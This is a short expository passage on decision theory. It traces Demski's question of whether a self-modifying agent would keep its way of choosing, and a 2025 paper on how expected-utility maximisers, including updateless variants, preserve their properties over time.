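In 2021, Demski suggested that one way to compare permissive and restrictive theories was to ask whether an agent that could modify itself would keep its way of choosing. His later work returns to this question. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their properties over time. It studies several versions of updateless decision theory, which evaluates whole policies from the standpoint of an agent that has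 not yet learned anything. None of the proposals in Demski's 2021 essay was updateless, and he acknowledged there that they would not handle the problems that updateless theories were devised to solve.
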